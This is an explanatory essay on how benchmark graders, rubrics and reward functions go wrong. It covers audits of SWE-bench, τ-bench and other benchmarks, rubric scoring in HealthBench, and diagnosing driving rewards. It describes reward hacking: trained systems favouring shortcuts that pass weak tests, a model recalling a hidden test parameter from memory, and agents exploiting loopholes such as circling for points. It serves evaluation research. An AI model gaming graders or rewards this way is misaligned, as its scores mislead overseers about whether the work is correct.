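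The "empty" answer should be whatever an agent could hand in without doing any work, which may be a file supplied with the task. In one task in TB-Science, a benchmark of research work, the agent has to write a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files include a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. The official tests reject this placeholder, but a grader that an AI agent had written for the same task accepted it because the grader checked little more than whether the answer was a point on the plate.

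### Four answers and a faulty grader

Suppose a shop's checkout program crashes when the basket is empty, and the task is to make it return a total of 0 instead. The developer who originally fixed it added a function called is_empty. The grader has one test, which loads is_empty and checks that the program returns a total of 0 for an empty basket.

| Answer | What it does | Correct? | Verdict | Reward minus average |
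|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fix | Adds is_empty; an empty basket costs 0 | Yes | Pass | +0.5 |
| Untouched program | Crashes on an empty basket | No | Fail | −0.5 |
| Another fix | An empty basket costs 0, without is_empty | Yes | Fail | −0.5 |
| Shortcut | Adds is_empty; every basket costs 0 | No | Pass | +0.5 |

The Oracle and NOP runs cover only the first two rows, so this grader passes both checks even though it misgrades the other two answers. It also ranks the shortcut above the untouched program, although the untouched program does charge people who buy something.

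The last column assumes a common training method in which the model answers the same task several times, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward minus the group's average. Training reinforces the shortcut exactly as much as the developer's fix, so the model will tend to drift towards the shortcut if it is easier to produce. Training also discourages the other correct fix as much as doing nothing, which pushes the model to guess the name of a function that nobody mentioned. If all four answers were correct fixes without is_empty, every reward would be 0, the same as the average, and the model would learn nothing from them.

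*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how grader errors affect training, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stall training or make it collapse. The shortcut is an error of that kind, but a model won't necessarily exploit one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a model trained on Python problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat during training, and the model still improved.

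### Why one passing reference proves so little

The reference and the tests often come from the same person, and in SWE-bench they come from the same change to the code. A reference will pass tests written around it, whether or not anybody else's solution would. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example much like the checkout program. One task is to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, read type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. A solution without a function of that name fails with an import error, however well it works.

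In another task, the developers had fixed three problems at once. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed.

*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes similar trouble found while reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench. One task was to set Linux permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. Some tests checked who could do what, but others inspected the permission settings directly, so a different arrangement that worked equally well might have failed. Bercovich also looks for reference scripts that go straight to the answer without investigating the problem, which the task's writer could do because they had set the problem up. Such a script passes the Oracle run, but someone with only the instructions might have no way to find the answer.

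The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also concludes that reference scripts are necessary but not sufficient, because they don't always follow the paths an agent may find. Beam's developers therefore added an adversarial agent that tried to get full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution.

### What audits of graders have found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that in seven, the grader's verdict was not a reliable sign of success. One of the agents they tested does nothing. In τ-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline and a retailer, and some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but giving no answer also leaves it unchanged. The do-nothing agent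 passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for a working agent based on GPT-4o. It also passed 6% of the retail tasks.

When the correct response is to refuse a customer's request, a grader that checks only the database can't both pass the expert solution and fail an empty answer. A correct refusal and an empty run leave the database in the same state, so the grader has to pass both or fail both. To separate them, it would have to check what the agent looked up or told the customer. The problem persists in the later τ²-bench, where Zhang and colleagues found that an empty run still gets full marks on 23 of 146 airline and banking tasks.

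OpenAI's audit looked for the opposite mistake, tests that reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed, three to a task. OpenAI later took 138 of the 500 that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%, while the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. Because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble solving, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

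A model can pass an unfair test by remembering the reference solution. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that had looked almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter, recalled from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents with a final human judgement found 200 of its 731 tasks broken (27.4%). Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). A model can still pass a broken task. The best pass rate is 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests that accept an incomplete fix probably explain some of those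 passes. For 9.4% of all the tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often.

Zhang and colleagues audit graders by altering reference solutions to make test answers that should clearly pass or fail. They remove a step or change a value to make a *near-miss*, which must fail, or add something harmless, such as an extra look-up, to make an *equivalent*, which must pass. On some benchmarks, they also delete one check from the grader to see whether any of their test answers would reveal that it is missing. When a verdict differs from the expected one, a person decides whether the grader or the test answer is wrong.

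| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 fail the empty run but pass a near-miss; 23 give the empty run full marks |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference with one block of changes removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 pass a wrong answer or fail a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 47 fail a correct paraphrase; 72 change their verdict on an identical answer |
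| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 pass a defective output |
| TB-Science | 39 | 3 pass a defective output |

On the 33 τ²-bench tasks in the first row, the grader caught only 53% of the near-misses on average, so an agent that skipped one required step would have passed about half the time. One grader in Agents' Last Exam compared five totals and gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". MCP-Atlas uses an AI model as its judge, and on 25 of its 500 tasks the judge gave less than full credit to a word-for-word copy of the reference answer.

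Zhang and colleagues found mostly lenient graders, while OpenAI found mostly strict ones, probably in large part because they examined different cases. OpenAI started from tasks that a model had failed, which include tasks where the grader wrongly rejected the model's answer. Most of Zhang and colleagues' test answers were damaged copies of the reference, which can reveal only leniency. The equivalent answers they tested barely differed from the reference, so it is not surprising that no τ²-bench task rejected one. A better way to check whether a grader is too strict is to have a second person solve the task without seeing the first solution.

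Other audits also check only one kind of verdict. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit that found 15.3% of 150 fail verdicts across five computer-use benchmarks were wrong but examined no pass verdicts.

Selecting hard tasks makes overly strict graders more common, because a task that nobody can pass looks hard. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* searched more than 50 benchmarks for tasks that leading models usually failed, and rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. After several rounds of repairs to the graders, an AI judge disagreed with them on 48 of 1,414 runs, or about 3%, so repeated auditing seems to work.

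Collections of training tasks have the same faults. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks for reinforcement learning, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that some tasks in TMax, a collection of terminal tasks, leak the answer and others have a wrong reference answer. The Oracle run can't detect a wrong reference answer, because a grader built around that answer will accept it and reject correct ones.

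Checking against a reference solution is especially important for graders written by AI agents. Zhang and colleagues had eight agent systems write graders for Terminal-Bench tasks without access to the reference solutions. Their own system's graders failed an empty answer on 97% of the tasks but passed the reference solution on only 45%. The other seven systems' graders passed it on 30% to 42%, partly because some of those systems often failed to deliver a working grader. Most of these graders would have passed a check that used only empty answers.

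### When professionals score badly on a rubric

Pass-or-fail tests don't suit a medical question, to which one answer can be better than another in many ways. Developers often use a rubric instead, a list of criteria that each carry points. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives the formula as

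score = total points for the criteria met / sum of all the positive points

with anything below 0 raised to 0. Suppose a patient describes crushing chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining which symptoms are dangerous and 5 for asking about medication. A doctor who writes only "Call an ambulance now" scores 10/20, or 0.5. A longer answer that meets all three criteria scores 1.

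Physicians' answers also score low. For HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of clinical work, OpenAI had physicians answer questions in their own specialty. TechTarget reports that they had unlimited time and access to the web, and that physicians also wrote the rubrics. The physicians' answers scored 43.7, according to Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own. About a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should, if anything, have made the benchmark harder for the models than for the physicians.

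Either the rubrics undervalue good medical advice, or the physicians' answers really were weaker. The chest-pain example shows how a rubric could be at fault. It adds up points for everything an answer might usefully include, and an experienced doctor may leave most of that out on purpose. Training on such a rubric would teach a model to pad its answers. (A correction for length can reduce this problem, and Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *InclusionMed*, report length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional.)

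A bad rubric can mislead a good judge. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people judged which of two answers was better in 100 cases. They were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with AI-written ones. This result applies less to HealthBench Professional, because physicians wrote its rubrics.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gives better evidence that the physicians' answers were weaker. A separate panel of physicians compared answers by physicians and by models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above the physicians on every quality it judged, including accuracy, communication and completeness. It also found medical faults beyond brevity, as the physicians' answers more often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information they needed. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and it describes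 the test cases as representative health conversations, not the HealthBench Professional cases. The result makes weaker answers the more likely explanation but doesn't rule out faults in particular rubrics.

Experts score low on some rubrics but high on others. In *EuroExec* (2026), which covers 413 questions about executive decisions, human experts met the passing standard on more than 90% of the questions, while the best models met it on about half.

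When an expert's answer scores low, a tester can ask other experts, who have not seen the rubric, to compare it with a model's higher-scoring answer. If they prefer the expert's answer, the rubric has ranked that pair wrongly, and the tester can check the criteria the expert missed one at a time. If they prefer the model's answer and cite the same omissions that lowered the expert's score, changing the rubric until the expert passes would make the rubric worse.

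## Finding and repairing the cause of a wrong ranking

When a reward ranks a pair wrongly, one of its weights may be off, or it may lack a measurement, count something twice or give credit for a habit instead of a result. Sometimes the reward is right and the person who ranked the pair made a mistake. A tester can usually narrow down the cause by splitting the two returns into their terms. Changing a weight until the order comes out right is the quickest fix, but it works only if the weight was the problem.

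### Splitting the return into terms

Most hand-written rewards are weighted sums, so the difference between two returns is a weighted sum too:

G(A) − G(B) = w₁(x₁(A) − x₁(B)) + w₂(x₂(A) − x₂(B)) + …

Here x₁(A) is the first measurement summed along trajectory A, and w₁ is its weight. If people prefer B, every positive term contributes to the wrong ranking.

The table does this for Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's roundabout reward, using figures from Knox and colleagues' audit. That reward is one of the seven that rank a crash above a parked car.

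| Term | Crash halfway | Parked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | +625 | 0 | +625 |
| Steering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Leaving the lane | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Time | −12.5 | −50 | +37.5 |
| **Return** | **601.5** | **−50** | **+651.5** |

Removing the speed term would not repair the ranking, even though it is the largest term. The crash would still score 26.5 points more than the parked car, because the reward subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second. The crash ends the run after 12.5 seconds, while the parked car keeps losing points until the 50-second time limit.

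The tester should also use the reward values that the learner actually receives. Knox's lecture slides give an example reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the learning algorithm clips every reward to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes −1. A car that crashes on nearly half its trips and reaches its destination on the rest then scores better than one that stays parked.

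Once the tester knows which terms reverse the order, the cause is usually one of these:

| Cause | Typical sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Every term measures something people care about, but one outweighs the rest | Change the weight |
| Missing measurement | The terms barely differ, but people strongly prefer one trajectory | Add a measurement |
| Double counting | Two terms change whenever the same event happens | Count the event once |
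| Shaping treated as a goal | The term rewards a way of driving, not a result | Remove it or move it to a separate function |
| Time limit | Changing the limit changes the order | Decide whether the deadline is real |
| Human judgement | The judges change their minds, or never saw what mattered | Correct or drop the pair |

Double counting is easy to overlook because each term looks reasonable alone. Knox and colleagues describe a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, so a dent in the car counts under both. Neither penalty can be removed entirely, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair costs also cover wear. They therefore split the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other property and damage to the car, and drop the last part.

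Whether a time limit belongs in the reward depends on whether anybody would mind the delay. Knox and colleagues suspect that most limits in the driving papers exist only to keep training runs short. If so, the parked car's 50-point loss depends on a number chosen for convenience. If lateness does matter, the roundabout reward is still wrong, because it doesn't penalize the delay that a crash causes the passenger. Penalizing the crashed run for the remaining 37.5 seconds would remove the advantage of ending early.

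### Shaping treated as a goal

Knox and colleagues counted reward shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers, and some of it penalises good driving. One reward subtracts points for every lane change, even one that gives more room to a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Another subtracts points while the turn signal is on, presumably to stop needless signalling, but this also penalises signalling before a turn.

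Jaritz and colleagues reported this effect in their racing game, where the trained cars missed the best path partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Of the papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. Only two of the eight, including the racing paper, acknowledged using it, and none separated the shaping from the reward for the outcome.

One way to tell shaping from a real goal is to ask whether anyone would care about the quantity if the trip otherwise turned out the same. People would still care about fuel, because somebody pays for it, but hardly anyone would care how far the car had been from the lane centre. The distinction also matters for trade-offs, since it is worth burning extra fuel to avoid a collision but not worth accepting a greater risk of collision to stay centred.

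The simplest repair is to reward the result. Knox's slides use a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal square quickly. If the agent gets +1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move, it does best by stepping back and forth forever, because it stops earning points once it reaches the goal. If it instead gets −1 for every move until it arrives, its return is minus the number of moves, so it does best by taking as few moves as possible, as the designer wanted.

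When a system can't learn from results alone, Knox recommends writing the shaping reward as a separate function and plotting the return with and without it during training. If the shaped return rises while the unshaped return falls, the system is getting better at collecting the shaping reward and worse at the task. Keeping the functions separate also lets a tester check the goal on its own, though the sum still needs checking because the system trains on it.

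### Preferences as limits on the weights

When the fault is a weight, the ranked pairs show how far to move it. Suppose a reward gives P points per kilometre of progress and subtracts C points for a collision and L points for each second out of the lane. If people prefer a parked car to one that crashes after 0.5 km, then

0 > 0.5P − C, so C > 0.5P

The collision weight must be more than half the progress weight. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, so we can set P to 1. Two more preferences then set a lower and an upper bound on L.

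| People prefer | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Staying parked | Crashing after 0.5 km | C > 0.5 |
| Driving 0.9 km in the lane | Driving 1 km and drifting out of the lane for 2 s | 0.9 > 1 − 2L, so L > 0.05 |
| Passing a stopped van (1 km, 3 s out of the lane) | Waiting behind it (0.4 km) | 1 − 3L > 0.4, so L < 0.2 |

Any reward with C above 0.5 and L between 0.05 and 0.2 ranks all three pairs correctly. A value well inside the range is safer. With L at 0.19, passing the van wins by 0.43 to 0.4, but it loses if the manoeuvre takes 3.2 seconds instead of 3. With L at 0.1, it wins by a wide margin.

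These pairs set no upper limit on C, and their lower limit is far too low, because matching the risk human drivers take requires a much larger penalty. A preference about a gamble can set an upper limit. If people would rather make a 1 km trip with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing halfway than stay at home, C must be below about a million.

Muslimani and colleagues likewise define a reward as agreeing with a person if it satisfies such an inequality for every ranked pair. A tester can solve the inequalities by hand when there are three weights, and when there are more, a standard linear-programming routine will find suitable weights or show that none exist.

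### When no weights will do

Now suppose people also prefer waiting behind the van to pulling out into oncoming traffic. If the car is lucky enough not to hit anything, that drive also covers 1 km with 3 seconds out of the lane. The new condition is

0.4 > 1 − 3L, so L > 0.2

But passing the van safely requires L to be below 0.2, so no value satisfies both, and further tuning can only move the error from one pair to the other. Raising the collision penalty doesn't help, because neither drive includes a collision. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network wouldn't help either, because the network would receive the same three numbers for both drives (1 km, no collisions, 3 seconds) and would have to give them the same score.

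The reward needs another measurement, and the choice takes some care. Time in the opposite lane is tempting, but it could be 3 seconds for both drives. Time in the path of an approaching vehicle separates them, at 0 seconds for the safe pass and 3 for the dangerous one. If the reward subtracts V points for each of those seconds, the condition becomes

0.4 > 1 − 3L − 3V, so L + V > 0.2

If L is 0.1, any V above 0.1 works, and the other three pairs stay in the right order as long as there was no oncoming traffic on those drives.

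Before adding anything, the tester should ask the judges why they chose as they did. If they mention the oncoming car, they have named the missing measurement. If they can't point to a difference, and they reverse their choice on a second viewing, the pair probably doesn't belong in the test.

Sometimes a weighted sum can't produce the ranking even though the measurements differ. Knox and colleagues mention success that depends on a combination of outcomes, such as reaching the destination without a collision. Suppose every other result is equally worthless. A car that crashes without arriving must score the same as one that stays parked, so the collision penalty must be zero. But a car that arrives after a collision must also score the same as the parked car, so the penalty must cancel the whole reward for arriving. A single term for arriving without a collision solves this.

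### From objectives to weights: Shi and Knox's framework

Repairing a reward one pair at a time can be slow. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a way to build a reward that agrees with people's preferences from the start.

The designer lists the objectives of the task and asks why each one matters. Avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money, so time and cost replace them on the list. A rule about staying in the middle of the lane probably wouldn't stay on the list. The designer then chooses a measure for each remaining objective, such as trip time in seconds.

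A poor measurement can bring the original problem back. Shi and Knox suggest measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). By these measures, an emergency stop that saves a cyclist could look worse than brushing against the cyclist at walking pace. They recommend using several measurements when a system could exploit a single one, and that would help here too.

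The next step removes redundant measurements. The designer draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects and gives each measurement a cost. A measurement is covered if the reward includes it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. Suppose harsh braking and sharp turns are the only causes of passenger discomfort. If each costs 1 to measure and a passenger survey costs 10, the designer can include braking and turning for a total of 2 and leave out the survey.

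Shi and Knox prove that finding the set with the lowest total weight is equivalent to the minimum-cut problem, which is to separate two sides of a network by removing connections with the lowest total weight. Standard algorithms solve it efficiently. But the result depends on the graph being right. If passengers also dislike tailgating and the graph omits it, the reward will ignore it too. Replacing discomfort with its causes also moves the reward back towards shaping, because a necessary emergency stop now loses points.

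The last step finds the weights by asking people to compare made-up trajectories. Each answer gives an inequality like those above, and the method chooses questions that cut the remaining range roughly in half. In the driving example, L lies between 0.05 and 0.2, with a midpoint of 0.125. At that value, driving 1 km with 4 seconds out of the lane scores the same as driving 0.5 km in the lane. Whichever drive people prefer, the answer eliminates half the range, and ten such answers would narrow it to about 0.00015.

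With several weights, the range becomes a region with many dimensions, and the method cuts through its centre. The number of questions grows in proportion to

n log(nR/ε)

where n is the number of weights, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the acceptable error. Shi and Knox take this bound from earlier optimisation methods. Their paper has no experiments, with people or in simulation, so it doesn't show whether people can answer such questions reliably.

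The method cannot detect a wrong answer. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never contradict each other, but this is true whatever people answer, because either answer to a question leaves some weights possible. Suppose the right value of L is 0.08 and someone answers the question at 0.125 wrongly. The range becomes 0.125 to 0.2, and every later correct answer moves the estimate down towards 0.125 without reaching 0.08. A tester could catch this by occasionally asking a question that earlier answers should already have settled.

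*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested a related method on people. The robot first learns weights from demonstrations and works out which aspects of the task the person demonstrated poorly, such as keeping a coffee mug away from bystanders. It discards what it learned about those aspects, then asks the person to compare trajectories that differ in them and explains what to look at. In simulation, discarding the unreliable weights improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In the user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

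An answer in this method makes some weights more likely and others less likely without ruling any out, so a single mistake does less damage. But the robot assumes that people consider only what it told them to look at. If one trajectory also passes over a hot stove and the person reacts to that, the robot will attribute the choice to something else.

### Overfitting by trial and error

Designers usually skip this kind of diagnosis and work by trial and error, as all eight teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues did. Booth and colleagues compare this with overfitting in machine learning, where a model does well on its training data and badly on anything new. Here the "training data" are the conditions in which the designer tries out the reward: the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment. A reward r₁ is overfit to some conditions D₁ if another reward r₂ does worse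 there but better across the full range of conditions D:

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁), but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

where M is how well agents trained on the reward do at the real task.

Booth and colleagues found a weak correlation between their rankings of the grid-world rewards by M when they changed the learning rate. The rankings also had little in common when they changed other conditions.

| Condition changed | Rewards | Correlation between rankings |
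|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairings of four algorithms) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

The discount-factor results are the least surprising, because changing the discount factor can change which trajectory the reward ranks higher. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm doesn't affect that ranking, yet it changed the results almost as much. The scores also add up performance over all of training, so a reward that leads to slow learning scores poorly even if the agent ends up doing well. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in learning speed, which are weak evidence of whether the reward describes the task.

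One participant in their user study shows how this misleads a designer. An early version of the participant's reward led to a score of 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm under standard settings. After more editing, the participant submitted a reward whose numbers were 50 to 150 times larger, one with its sign changed, and the score in the same test was 1,031. Larger numbers can disrupt learning even when they leave the order of the returns unchanged, so part of the drop may be unrelated to the behavior the reward favors.

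Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that helps the algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second without changing the task. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for this tuning. They also accept it when watching a trained system changes the designer's mind about what good behaviour is. The designer should then revise the reward that defines the task.

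### Keeping some ranked pairs for a final test

A designer can also overfit to ranked pairs. Adjusting the weights until the reward ranks every pair correctly shows only that the reward fits those pairs. The usual remedy in machine learning, holding out some of the data, works here too. Suppose the designer had tuned the driving reward on the first three preferences, chosen L = 0.1, and held out the oncoming-traffic pair. The dangerous drive would score 0.7 and waiting would score 0.4, so the final test would have exposed the missing measurement.

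The pairs set aside should come from different situations, because two pairs from the same scene test almost the same thing. One participant in the grid-world study warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that condition. The function worked in the easy layouts, so more pairs from those layouts would not have revealed the mistake.

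Passing a small final test is weak evidence that a reward is correct. A reward that ranks all 20 of 20 independent pairs correctly could still be wrong on up to 14% of similar pairs, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 pairs, all ranked correctly. This is realistic, since one researcher judged more than twice as many for the Lunar Lander study.

The final test also works only once. If the reward fails and the designer uses the failed pairs to repair it, those pairs become part of the tuning set, and the next version must be tested on new ones.

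## Why a reward that passes can still fail in training

A system trained on a reward can behave badly even if the reward ranks every held-out pair correctly. The test covers only behaviour that somebody recorded or thought of. Training pushes the system towards whatever behaviour earns the highest return, which may be unlike anything people ranked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose responses after training may have been rare or absent in the data people ranked.

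A system that looks fine after a short trial run can still fail after longer training. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) tested imperfect rewards in a wide range of environments and found that, beyond some point, optimizing the reward further often lowered real performance.

### Driving in circles

Suppose a car's destination is 1 km due north. The reward function gives 1 point for each metre the car drives north, nothing for driving in any other direction, and −2,000 points for a crash. The car travels at 10 metres per second, and a run ends when it arrives, crashes or reaches a ten-minute limit.

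| Drive | In the recordings? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight there | Yes | 1,000 |
| Stops 100 m short | Yes | 900 |
| Stays parked | Yes | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | Yes | −1,500 |
| Goes round a block 12 times, then drives there | No | 2,200 |

The returns rank the four recorded drives in the order most people would choose, so the TAC is 1. But each lap of a block with 100-metre sides earns 100 points, because the reward counts the 100 metres driven north and subtracts nothing for the 100 metres driven south. Twelve laps take eight minutes and earn 1,200 points, and the car still has time to reach its destination. More recordings of ordinary driving wouldn't reveal the problem, because hardly anyone drives like this.

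Subtracting a point for each metre driven south would remove the gain from circling, since a lap would then earn nothing. The CARLA reward's progress term already works this way. The time limit also affects which behaviour scores highest. With a limit of two minutes, the car couldn't complete a lap and still arrive, so going straight there would score highest. Raising the limit to ten minutes would make circling score higher than going straight, although the reward function is the same.

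A boat in the racing game CoastRunners did much the same thing. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, but scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) uses the same boat to illustrate how reward shaping can change the best policy when it isn't potential-based. When people played, a higher score probably did go with a better race, so the reward could well have passed a test on human games.

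### Editing out the bad part

When a trained system does something undesirable, the tester needs to know whether the reward encouraged it. The minimal edit that Knox and colleagues recommend helps to show whether it did. If removing the bad part lowers the return, the reward probably has a loophole.

For the circling car, the edit cuts the 12 laps and leaves the rest of the drive unchanged. The return falls from 2,200 to 1,000, so the reward scores the drive higher with the laps than without them. If the return had risen, the reward would have ranked the two drives correctly, and the circling would probably have come from poor learning. A designer who only watched the car couldn't tell these two cases apart and might rewrite a reward that was fine.

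The edited trajectory has to be something the system could really have done. Suppose a car cuts in front of a cyclist, and the tester edits the trajectory to keep the car in its lane. The cyclist would then have ridden differently, so the tester needs to replay the scene in a simulator.

Knox and colleagues saw no blatant reward loopholes in the driving papers they reviewed. They suspect that the designers had already noticed any and removed them by trial and error. Subtler loopholes are harder to spot because the system still does the task, only less well than it could.

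### When developers train on a driving score

Some developers use PDMS, the NAVSIM driving score, as a reward for training planners. Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after such training. The first number in each table cell is for the planner trained to imitate human driving, and the second is for the same planner after reinforcement learning. The reward was PDMS for ReCogDrive-2B and NoRD. Qwen-Drive's reward was similar but also favoured staying close to the recorded human trajectory.

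| | ReCogDrive-2B | Qwen-Drive | NoRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.738 → 0.846 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.946 → 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.813 → 0.827 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Heading jitter measures how abruptly the planned path changes its rate of turning. For ReCogDrive-2B it more than tripled while the score went up. (Qwen-Drive's small drop in direction could be chance.)

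Part of the explanation is that PDMS leaves things out, including driving direction, which it gives no weight. For each of 42 pairs, Zhu and colleagues took a trajectory that followed the route and made a wrong-way version by shifting it sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same. Because PDMS ignores direction, the two versions scored almost the same on average. When the researchers recalculated the scores with direction weighted as heavily as progress, the wrong-way versions scored 0.278 lower on average. With direction as a multiplier, the gap was 0.797.

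PDMS also scores some measurements as pass or fail, which hides any difference between two passes. A smooth ride and a barely acceptable one earn the same points for comfort. Comfort is the clearest case, because only 0.14% of 291,504 evaluated plans failed it. Zhu and colleagues also looked at the 800 candidate trajectories that the planner DiffusionDrive v2 considers for each scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates with different amounts of jitter tied for the top score.

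Finally, NAVSIM scores the simulated car's motion, not the plan, and the controller that steers the car along the plan smooths out much of the plan's roughness. After training, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in its plans but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated car. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's plans, they removed at least 70% of the heading jitter, but the average score changed by less than 0.01.

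In one scene that Zhu and colleagues chose as an illustration, a visibly oscillating plan from DiffusionDrive v2 scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878. That scene is far from typical. Across the set of scenes it came from, the human averaged 0.933 and DiffusionDrive v2 averaged 0.696.

### Gains that depend on the controller

A car can drive smoothly even when its planner produces a rough plan, because the controller makes up for it. Zhu and colleagues accept that this isn't a fault in itself. But the planner's higher score then reflects the planner and controller together, and may not hold with a different controller.

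They tested this in WorldEngine, a simulator in which the planner receives the result of its driving and makes a new plan every half-second. They ran 288 difficult four-second scenes twice, once with the usual controller and once with the car moving exactly as planned. The scores are again from before and after reinforcement learning.

| Planner | Usual controller | Plan followed exactly |
|---|---|---|
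| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Training improved ReCogDrive-2B and Qwen-Drive when they ran with the usual controller, but made them much worse without it, when the car followed their plans exactly. For Qwen-Drive, training cut the number of scenes in which the car left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 without it.

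Qwen-Drive's successive plans suggest how this happened. In an earlier run of the exact-following test, 83% of the trained planner's plans slowed the car between half a second and one second ahead. But in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan raised the speed that the previous plan had set for the same moment, so the slowdown kept moving later. The version that only imitated people did this in one scene. In one case, the trained planner accelerated the car from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds, and the car left the road.

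Scoring single plans would not have shown this. When Zhu and colleagues held Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed for the whole four seconds, switching off the controller changed the trained planner's average score by only 0.005.

The results don't show how often this would happen on real roads. The scenes came from a list of another planner's failures, and the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Zhu and colleagues also don't claim that the planners learned to rely on the controller through training, which would take further experiments to establish.

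NoRD is an important counterexample, which shows that an incomplete reward can cause harm but does not always do so. It improved on most measures, including driving direction, which its reward ignored, and it kept its gains under both ways of driving. One reason may be that it had more basic driving skill left to learn. The share of its plans without a disqualifying collision or road departure rose from 82% to 92%, and even after training its PDMS was below ReCogDrive-2B's starting score. NoRD also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories derived from human driving, which may prevent very strange plans, though nobody has tested this.

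### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

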